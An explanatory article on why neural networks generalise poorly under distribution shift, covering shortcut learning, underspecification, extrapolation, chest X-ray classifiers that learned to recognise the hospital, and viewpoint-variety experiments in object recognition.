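# Brittle prediction in neural networks: how the choice and richness of training data affect generalisation

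## What brittle prediction is and what makes training data rich

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training adjusts these weights using examples that pair an input with its correct answer, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or a month of rainfall with the river level that followed. The trained network then predicts answers for new inputs. Neural networks read medical scans, forecast the weather and write text, and many are very accurate on new examples of the kind they trained on.

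A neural network is brittle if it predicts accurately on new cases from the population that supplied its training examples but does much worse after a change in the inputs that the task should tolerate. For example, a classifier that recognises cows in pastures may fail on a cow standing on a beach. Failing on tractors would not make it brittle, because recognising tractors is not its task. The training data are the obvious possible cause of brittleness, but the network's design, its training objective and the test on which it did well can also contribute.

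### What training optimises

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$. The network computes a prediction $f(x_i)$, and a loss function $\ell$ turns the gap between prediction and answer into a number, zero for a perfect prediction and larger for a worse one. For a river level this might be the squared error. Training adjusts the weights to make the average small:

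$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i, f(x_i))$$

People want a low loss on cases they have not collected yet, so they usually shuffle their examples, keep some out of training, and compute the average loss on those. The held-out examples come from the same population as the training examples (the training distribution, $P$), so their average loss is a good estimate of the expected loss on that population, $R_P(f)$. This is called an in-distribution test, and it catches overfitting, where a network has memorised its training examples and gets new ones wrong.

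Held-out accuracy is much weaker evidence about populations other than the one the data came from, because an average weights each kind of case by how often it occurs. Suppose one cow photograph in 10,000 shows a beach. A network that gets all of those wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of held-out accuracy on cows, which nobody will notice, but it would be useless at a seaside farm. If the collection contains no beaches, the held-out loss does not depend on how the network handles them.

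Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a limit on how far the two losses can drift apart. Write $Q$ for the population the network meets in use. Under smoothness conditions on the network and the loss, their bound has the form

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + a\,S_{\text{inputs}} + b\,S_{\text{answers}}$$

Here $S_{\text{inputs}}$ measures how far the inputs have moved, and $S_{\text{answers}}$ measures how much the correct answers differ between an old input and the new input matched to it. The factor $b$ depends only on the loss function, while $a$ depends on the loss function and also grows with the steepness of the function the network computes. A held-out test measures only $R_P$, the first term on the right. The right-hand side is an upper bound on $R_Q$, and $R_Q$ may be far below it, but a low $R_P$ does not guarantee a low $R_Q$ when the other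 terms are unknown.

### How the cases can change

A distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$. Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the relation between inputs and answers has changed.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the distribution of correct answers for any given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and used at night. The pixels that show a pedestrian are different after dark, but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

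In a label shift, the frequency of each label, $p(y)$, changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of an epidemic, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. Suppose 80% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of people without it do. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient who coughs has a 7% chance of having it. If 10% have it, that chance rises to 47%, and a network trained before the epidemic will greatly underestimate it.

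In a concept shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, stays the same, but the distribution of outputs for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, changes. For example, the flats on a street may be the same as they were ten years ago but sell for twice as much.

These definitions have an important problem when applied to extrapolation, meaning prediction for inputs or outcomes beyond the range covered in training. Covariate shift assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both populations. But the training population's $p(y \mid x)$ is undefined where that population has no cases, and Chen and Xia show that any value can be filled in there without contradicting the training distribution. (Their solution is to compare each new case with nearby training cases instead of identical ones.) No amount of training data from within the original range can therefore establish whether the same relation holds outside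 it. That requires a further assumption, and in practice much of it comes from the network's design.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the cases that matter. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and illustrated it by training a network to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. In the training set, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched shape, it did no better than guessing, so it had evidently learned the objects' position rather than their shape.

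At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also pass an in-distribution test, which uses new cases from the same source. An overfitted rule would fail that test, but a shortcut fails only when its cue no longer matches the right answer. Chest X-ray networks that relied on recognising the hospital are a well-known medical example.

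The star-and-moon result also depended on the network's design. The network was fully connected, with separate weights for every position in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights across the whole picture, could not have taken this particular shortcut, even with the same poor data.

Underspecification means that many different learned rules fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. Which predictor it returns then depends on seemingly unimportant choices, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights.

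They tested this by training a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Underspecification explains this variation between networks, but it does not by itself explain the much larger fall from 76% to 20%, which all fifty networks shared.

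Shortcuts and underspecification often occur together, as with the stars and moons, but one can occur without the other. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show. If so, a network needs the ink to get the best possible score on the training population, and every well-trained network will have the same defect, which comes from the training population rather than from underspecification. Retraining with different seeds helps to distinguish the two cases, since a defect built into the data should recur in every run, while one caused by underspecification varies between runs.

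### Four meanings of "rich"

It is natural to respond to all this by asking for richer data, but the phrase covers several things that do different work.

The simplest kind of richness is volume, the number of training examples. More examples make the training average a better estimate of $R_P$ and add rarer cases, if the population contains any. They do not reduce the difference between $P$ and $Q$.

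Variety is how much the examples differ along the dimensions that matter for the task. It often grows with volume, so the informative experiments change one while holding the other fixed. *DIVE* (2026) did this for language models that operate software tools. With the total held at 12,000 training tasks, spreading them over four domains of tools instead of one improved results on unfamiliar tools. Growing a single kind of task from 12,000 to 48,000 mainly improved performance on tasks of that kind, and the smaller, varied set still produced better results on the out-of-distribution benchmarks. For the robot model *π0.7* (2026), removing the most diverse fifth of the training data hurt performance on unseen tasks more than removing a random fifth.

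A driving experiment is harder to interpret. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026), a model trained on 63,000 scenes from two collections had a 16.5% lower error score than one trained on 63,000 scenes from a single collection. Of the two, only the mixed model had trained on scenes from the test collection, so familiarity could account for some of the gain. But the mixed model also did better than a model trained on 200,000 scenes from the test collection alone (0.228 against 0.264, where lower is better). Familiarity cannot explain that result, though the comparison is between separately trained models.

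The data also has to vary in the right way. *EgoVerse* (2026) separately varied the people demonstrating a household task and the scenes they did it in, while keeping the amount of data fixed. New scenes reduced prediction error on recorded data most reliably. The study did not measure whether a robot could do the task.

Data can also be rich in that the true cue varies independently of the accidental ones. A varied collection can lack this kind of richness. If it shows hundreds of breeds of cow in every kind of weather, but always on grass, the animal and the background are still perfectly confounded.

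Finally, a single measurement or label can reveal more or less. D'Amour and colleagues have a neat example from epidemic forecasting, using a simulated disease so that the model itself is exactly right. The number of infected people $I$ in a population of $N$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $S$ is the number still susceptible, $\beta$ the transmission rate and $D$ the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts determine that difference and nothing else. Take a disease with $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$, and another with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$. Both grow at 0.3 per day. The first peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%.

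Counting early cases more often, or in more towns, barely helps to determine $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A clinical study of how long patients stay infectious would supply $D$ directly, and the case counts would then give $\beta$. Similarly, an outline drawn around a cow shows which part of the photograph the label "cow" refers to, which the word alone does not. A training objective that uses the outline could favour the animal over the grass even if every cow stood on grass.

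### A million cows on grass

Suppose a training set has 500,000 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500,000 of camels, all on sand. A rule that classifies by the animal and a rule that classifies by the background both get every photograph right, so their average losses are equal. Both rules also score 100% on a held-out test set drawn from the same collection. Adding more photographs would not distinguish the two rules as long as every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand.

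If we now add 100 photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal rule is still perfect, but the background rule gets 100 out of 1,000,100 wrong. That is an error rate of only 0.01%, but minimising the average loss now favours the animal rule, whereas both rules fitted the original million photographs equally well.

However, a network can instead keep the background rule and memorise the hundred exceptions one by one, which also brings the training loss to zero. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found signs of this in certain neurons that strongly affected accuracy on the exceptional training examples but had little effect on the regular ones.

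LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) also prove, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, that exceptions can be too rare to stop a network from relying on a shortcut. They study inputs of $d$ bits, where the right answer depends on whether two particular bits differ, and a third bit agrees with the answer in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. The third bit is the simpler pattern, and a two-layer network learns it first. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, a network trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut gets nearly all regular cases right and nearly all exceptions wrong. When $\lambda$ stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

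The number of exceptions needed seems to depend on the network. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on lists of five whole numbers. The task was to tell whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. When 10% of the training lists were exceptions, transformers with two layers and two attention heads scored perfectly on a test made entirely of exceptions in 23 of 30 runs, while one-layer transformers did so in 1 of 60.

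Surprisingly, when exceptions made up 50% of the data, so that the shortcut carried no information, the two-layer, two-head transformers succeeded in none of 30 runs. Chou and Hoang suggest that when the shortcut handles most examples almost perfectly, those examples stop contributing to the weight updates, and the exceptions, which the model still gets wrong, dominate. Their measurements fit this account but do not establish it as the cause. Odd-or-even sums are also known to be hard for neural networks, so the failure on balanced data may not carry over to recognising cows. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that full independence between the cues is always best.

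Waterbirds is a benchmark that more closely resembles the cow example. Its 4,795 training images combine photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are rare. Ordinary training on the average loss reached 60% accuracy on the rare combinations, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). An objective that focuses on the worst-performing combination reached 83% with the same images. So the objective caused some of the failure, although the better method also required a background label for each image, which is extra information of the kind an outline provides.

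Another approach retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a small dataset in which all combinations are equally common. It assumes that the network already has usable features for the animal but weights them badly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) conclude in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that this can raise accuracy on the combination where it was lowest, but leaves the network susceptible to the shortcut.

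Even a small number of misleading training examples can do harm. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that 100 examples with an accidental cue, such as dim light or a grass background, were enough to teach a network a new shortcut, though they made up less than 0.2% of the training data.

Finding out which rule a network has learned requires test cases where the cues disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers this way. It checks whether a classifier outputs the label associated with a suspicious cue more often on texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label than on texts without the cue. A collection with no texts of the first kind can't be used for this check, and a network trained on it could not have learned from it that the cue is unreliable.

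### A curve beyond its data

In the cows and camels example, the training data lacks some combinations. Training data can also lack part of the input range, as in a second toy problem where we can work out the failure exactly. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single number as input, such a network computes a series of straight line segments joined end to end. In the toy problem, the network is trained to reproduce $x^2$ on the range from −3 to 3 and then evaluated at $x = 6$.

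Past the last corner there are no more training points and usually no more corners, so the last straight piece simply continues. Say it runs from 2.5 to 3 and meets the curve at both ends. Its slope is $(9 - 6.25)/0.5 = 5.5$, and at $x = 6$ it gives $9 + 3 \times 5.5 = 25.5$. The truth is 36. Denser training data allow a shorter last piece, with these results:

| Last piece starts at | Slope | Largest error on that piece | Prediction at 6 | Error at 6 |
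|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 24 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.0625 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| 2.9 | 5.9 | 0.0025 | 26.7 | 9.3 |
| 2.99 | 5.99 | 0.000025 | 26.97 | 9.03 |

The error inside the range falls by a factor of 10,000, so the line would do very well on an in-distribution test, but the error at 6 hardly changes. However dense the data, the line can only approach the tangent to the curve at 3, which is $6x - 9$ and gives 27 at $x = 6$.

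Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured the effect of extra data inside the range. They fitted $x^2$ with a network of twelve hidden units, first from 5 evenly spaced points and then from up to 150. The error within the range dropped from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of corners the network used rose only from 10 to 12, so the improvement came mostly from better-placed corners.

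A wider range of training data helps up to a point. With training data out to 6, the prediction at 6 is accurate, but the tangent at the new edge gives 72 at $x = 9$, where the true value is 81. The prediction three units past the edge is again too low by 9.

How a network fails to extrapolate depends partly on its units. When Rocha and colleagues used sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, the network's curve flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. River-flow forecasts run into a similar ceiling, whether the network is trained on one catchment or hundreds. Rocha and colleagues also describe work by Kang and colleagues, who found that networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant prediction as the inputs become stranger, so predictions do not always run off in a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues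 found that a two-layer network with units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic well, but a four-layer one did not.

Linear extrapolation is sometimes correct. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ over a range that includes the corner at zero extrapolates with almost no error, because $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces. Xu and colleagues prove that if the true relation is linear and the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin, a very wide two-layer ReLU network converges to the correct function everywhere, including far outside the data. In their experiments, holding one input dimension constant during training, or restricting some dimensions to one sign, made the errors much larger. They connect this to shortcuts with the example of camels that appear only in deserts. Some combinations of features are then missing from the training data, so the data don't cover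 every direction and the network may extrapolate wrongly.

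## Chest X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

A chest X-ray contains traces of the hospital where it was taken. Hospitals use different scanners and image-processing software, and their staff mark the patient's left or right side with different metal tokens. Hospitals also treat different patients, so a disease can be many times more common in one hospital's images than in another's. When a training set mixes images from several hospitals, these traces therefore help to predict the disease, just as a grassy background helps to predict that a photograph shows a cow.

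### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They trained one network on each collection and a third on both, and kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana for testing.

At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted an image as pneumonia when the radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility.

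The results below are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUC is the probability that the network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
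| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the mixed test, but at each hospital separately it was about as good as the network trained there alone. Most of its apparent gain came from recognising which hospital an image was from. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same test.

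The Indiana scores give no sign that pooling made the network worse there. The pooled network's 0.815 was the highest of the three, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences between the scores could easily be chance. The 0.931 was misleading, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not measure damage done by pooling, although it is often cited that way.

A separate network, trained to identify the hospital each image came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens helped but weren't necessary. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions per image were individually enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

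The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified every test image as coming from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

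### How pooling two hospitals creates a shortcut

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and the only visible sign of pneumonia is a hazy patch. At both hospitals, 60% of patients with pneumonia have the patch, and so do 20% of patients without it. The counts are invented:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Patch and pneumonia | Patch, no pneumonia | Risk with patch | Risk without patch |
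|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 600 | 240 | 120 | 67% | 25% |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 | 12 | 196 | 6% | 1% |
| Pooled | 420 | 1,580 | 252 | 316 | 44% | 12% |

Recognising the hospital doesn't help a network trained only on images from hospital A, because the hospital is always the same. In the pooled data, a network that uses only the patch should predict a 44% risk for every image with one, which is too low for A and far too high for B. If the network also detects the hospital, it can predict 67% for A and 6% for B. This lowers its average loss, so training favours using the hospital. As a result, a clear X-ray from A gets a higher predicted risk (25%) than a hazy one from B (6%).

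On a held-out mixture of both hospitals, a network that uses only the patch has an AUC of 0.70, and one that also uses the hospital has an AUC of 0.86. Within either hospital, both have an AUC of 0.70, because using the hospital doesn't make the network better at reading X-rays. The first table shows the same pattern.

If the network is then used at hospital C, where half the images resemble A's and half resemble B's for reasons unrelated to pneumonia, it ranks every A-like image above every B-like one. Its AUC drops to 0.60, lower than if it had ignored the hospital. If all of C's images resembled A's, the ranking would not suffer, but the predicted risks would be right only if C also had A's pneumonia rate.

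As with the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs, more data in the same proportions can't correct the network.

Zech and colleagues tested this mechanism with five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
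|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the network did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from Indiana. The improvement is far too large to be chance. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because the 95% interval around 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the interval for the balanced set, but it appears whichever hospital has the higher disease rate and grows with the imbalance.

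### COVID-19: every positive image from one source

Early in the pandemic, several groups built COVID-19 detectors from data in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a data set in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). It had 408 positive X-rays from a repository of images found in scientific papers and on websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They also assembled a data set they expected to be better, with positive and negative images both from the Valencia region of Spain, though still from separate collections.

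DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each data set and tested them on both. When the networks were tested on the data set they had not been trained on, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one case and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Taking both classes from one region had not solved the problem. Simpler networks had just as large a gap. The gap also remained when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so different definitions of "positive" are unlikely to explain it.

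To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To check these results, the researchers edited the images. When they replaced the left-right marker in one negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted probability.

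The networks may also have learned some real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained an image-generating network to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, it made the lungs hazier, as COVID-19 does, but also changed the markers and borders. An AUC of 0.70 or 0.76 at a new hospital does not come entirely from recognising disease. A network can recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at any hospital, and if these are related to COVID-19 in both the training data and the new hospital's data, using them raises the AUC there too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance.

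These networks probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### When a second hospital's data hurts

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested pooling under the conditions most favourable to it, by adding training images from a hospital that was also in the test. They used four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. For each label and each pair of hospitals, they compared a network trained on one hospital with a network trained on both. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and reported the lowest of the four figures, called the worst-group accuracy.

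Adding a second hospital's images to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). With the total number of training images held fixed, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of pooling came from having more images.

The errors shifted in the direction expected from a hospital shortcut. In the invented example, the shortcut makes the network more accurate on A's pneumonia patients and B's healthy patients, and less accurate on A's healthy patients and B's pneumonia patients. Compton and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Pneumonia detection often got worse, while detection of enlarged hearts nearly always improved. This may be because an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on recognising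 the hospital, but Compton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

These results are compatible with the pooled pneumonia network's good Indiana score because the two measures differ. Worst-group accuracy depends on the cut-off above which a network reports disease and reveals poor performance on a single group, whereas AUC does not depend on the cut-off and averages over patients.

Compton and colleagues also found that the internal features of every disease network distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from its training data. A network trained to name the hospital from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But a network trained on X-rays from one hospital could not have learned that the hospital predicts disease, so finding hospital information inside a network does not show that its diagnoses depend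 on that information.

### Recent tests at new hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. The convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings common to the NIH and Stanford labels, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings in the Hanoi images. The rise may be due to better labels, since panels of radiologists labelled the Hanoi test images, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from reports.

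The cut-offs transferred much less well. The same network detected 42% of patients with fluid in the lungs (oedema) at NIH, but only about one in 121 at Stanford. Oedema was far more common at Stanford, but a label shift alone would not change the share of oedema patients detected, so the images or the meaning of the label must have changed too. The network still ranked Stanford patients well, with an AUC above 0.82, so a new cut-off chosen on local cases could probably recover much of the loss.

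Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could warn a doctor of individual mistakes by the network. They took an error detector based on the network's confidence and added a measure of how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. This never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. Saliency maps helped to expose the COVID-19 shortcuts across many images, but that does not mean they can reliably flag a mistake about one patient.

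A network's performance can fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on its original test patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, collected over an overlapping but longer period.

Medical foundation models, which developers train on large image collections and then adapt to many tasks, have the same problem. In pathology, each laboratory's staining and scanning leave a signature in the images of tissue slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every model tested strongly represented the medical centre. Classifiers built on these models tended to confuse a cancer with other types from the same centre, which is evidence that the signature affected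 diagnoses.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692), but none was fully robust. Larger collections may also come from more centres, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of volume. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also compared models and found none that was uniformly robust.

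### What remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to balance the disease rates. Compton and colleagues did this by removing patients without the disease from the data of the hospital with the lower rate. In the invented example, B would keep its 20 pneumonia patients and only 30 of its 980 others, losing 95% of its images.

Balancing improved on unbalanced pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt performance, but it also beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Where pooling had already helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded data. Overall, balanced pooling was worse than training on a single hospital in 27% of comparisons, or 16% with the number of images held fixed.

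Reweighting keeps all the images and gives more weight to the rare combinations. Each of B's pneumonia images would count about 33 times, but the network would still have only the same 20 examples, and training would strongly reward memorising them. Compton and colleagues did not test reweighting, but they cite earlier work in which it performed about as well as discarding data. Neither reweighting nor discarding can fix the COVID-19 data sets, because they contain no negative images from the source of the positive ones.

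Another approach changes the training objective to discourage the network from representing the accidental cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia* (2020) did this for the direction of the X-ray beam and improved pneumonia detection at outside hospitals. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, found a related method unstable, with performance at the new hospital rising and then falling as they pushed the network harder to hide the source. Starting from a network pretrained on chest X-rays instead of everyday photographs raised their AUC at the new hospital from 0.82 to 0.87, but they no longer have the records to show how much this varied between runs.

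*AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) reports a comparison of six methods for training networks to handle MRI scans from unfamiliar scanners. The best method raised the average AUC for grading prostate cancer from 0.613 to 0.678, which is a real improvement, but an AUC of 0.678 is still weak.

Developers can also create the missing combinations. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that adds a chosen disease to an existing X-ray. Training a classifier on the edited images reduced its reliance on several shortcuts. But each edit added only one disease, which introduced a new accidental pattern, and the classifier tended to underpredict a disease when another was present. Models trained on much larger patient groups still did better on images from outside hospitals.

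Adding hospitals to the training data helps most when disease rates are similar across them. Careful data collection can also remove some shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

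### The tank detector that probably never existed

The best-known story about a shortcut has much weaker evidence behind it. An army supposedly trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work until someone noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

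*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces written versions of the story back to 1992 without finding an original source. The versions differ on whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether the clue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed, and how the mistake was discovered. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in the early 1960s, when he suggested that a network had learned to recognise brightness instead of tanks. There is no record of anyone confirming this. Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who worked on a real tank-recognition project in those years, reported no such failure, and a related study describes a processing step that removed overall brightness.

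The essay also argues that biased data sets seldom make a deployed system useless. The X-ray studies do not contradict this, since the networks kept some of their accuracy at other hospitals and doctors used few, if any, of them to guide treatment. The studies are better evidence than the tank story because most of the images are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

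## Object recognition trained on narrow and wide sets of pictures

The hospitals in the chest X-ray studies differed in their scanners, patients and labels all at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of variety in the training data. With rendered images or photographs of toys, researchers can choose which combinations of object and viewpoint a network is trained on. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) used such images to test whether convolutional networks can recognise a familiar object from an angle at which it never appeared in the training data.

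### Cars from few or many angles

One of Madan and colleagues' data sets shows five car models in computer-generated streets, each from five ranges of angle between the front and the side, which makes 25 combinations of model and angle. They kept five combinations for testing, chosen so that every model and every angle could still appear in training, but never in the tested pairings. Networks had to name both the model and the angle. For example, a network might train on a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, and then have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

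The training sets came from the other 20 combinations. Each set had 3,400 images, so a set that covered 10 combinations had 340 images of each, and a set that covered all 20 had 170 of each. Every model and every angle appeared equally often, so the sets differed in the variety of their images but not in the number.

Networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on combinations they had not seen. They did somewhat worse on new images of the combinations they had trained on, because each car's appearance varied more, which made the task harder. Someone choosing a training set by in-distribution accuracy would therefore have picked a narrow one. The same pattern held for 70,000 photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and for handwritten digits in nine positions or nine sizes.

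Madan and colleagues chose 3,400 images by enlarging the training set until accuracy on the unseen combinations levelled off, so more images of the same kind would have added little. They also ruled out the possibility that a wider training set helps only because it contains angles closer to the tested ones. When they started with the closest angles and added increasingly distant ones, accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose.

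The network's design also had a large effect. Engineers often train one network for two related tasks, with shared layers that feed a separate output for each task. This shared design did as well as two separate networks, or slightly better, on combinations from the training set, but much worse on unseen combinations. *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?* (Zewe, 2022) reports that the team at first thought this result was a bug and took several weeks to accept it. The number of neurons does not explain the difference, since a pair of small separate networks still did much better than a shared network with eight times as many neurons.

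To find out why, Madan and colleagues measured how specialised each neuron was. For a neuron that responds mainly to one category, they computed

$$\text{specialisation} = \sqrt{S \times I}, \qquad S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}$$

where $\hat a$ is the neuron's average activity for its preferred category, $\bar a$ is its average activity for the others, and $I$ is 1 minus the range of its activity across viewpoints of the preferred category. Suppose a neuron's activity is between 0.8 and 0.9 for a Thunderbird from any angle, with an average of 0.85, and averages 0.1 for other cars. Then $S$ is 0.79, $I$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.84. If its activity instead falls from 0.9 at the front of the Thunderbird to 0.1 at the side, with an average of 0.5, the score is only 0.37. The second neuron is little help with a Thunderbird from the side.

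Networks trained on more combinations had higher scores, and separate networks had higher scores than shared ones. This fits the idea that specialised neurons make it possible to recognise objects from new angles, although parallel trends are weaker evidence than an experiment that changed the neurons directly.

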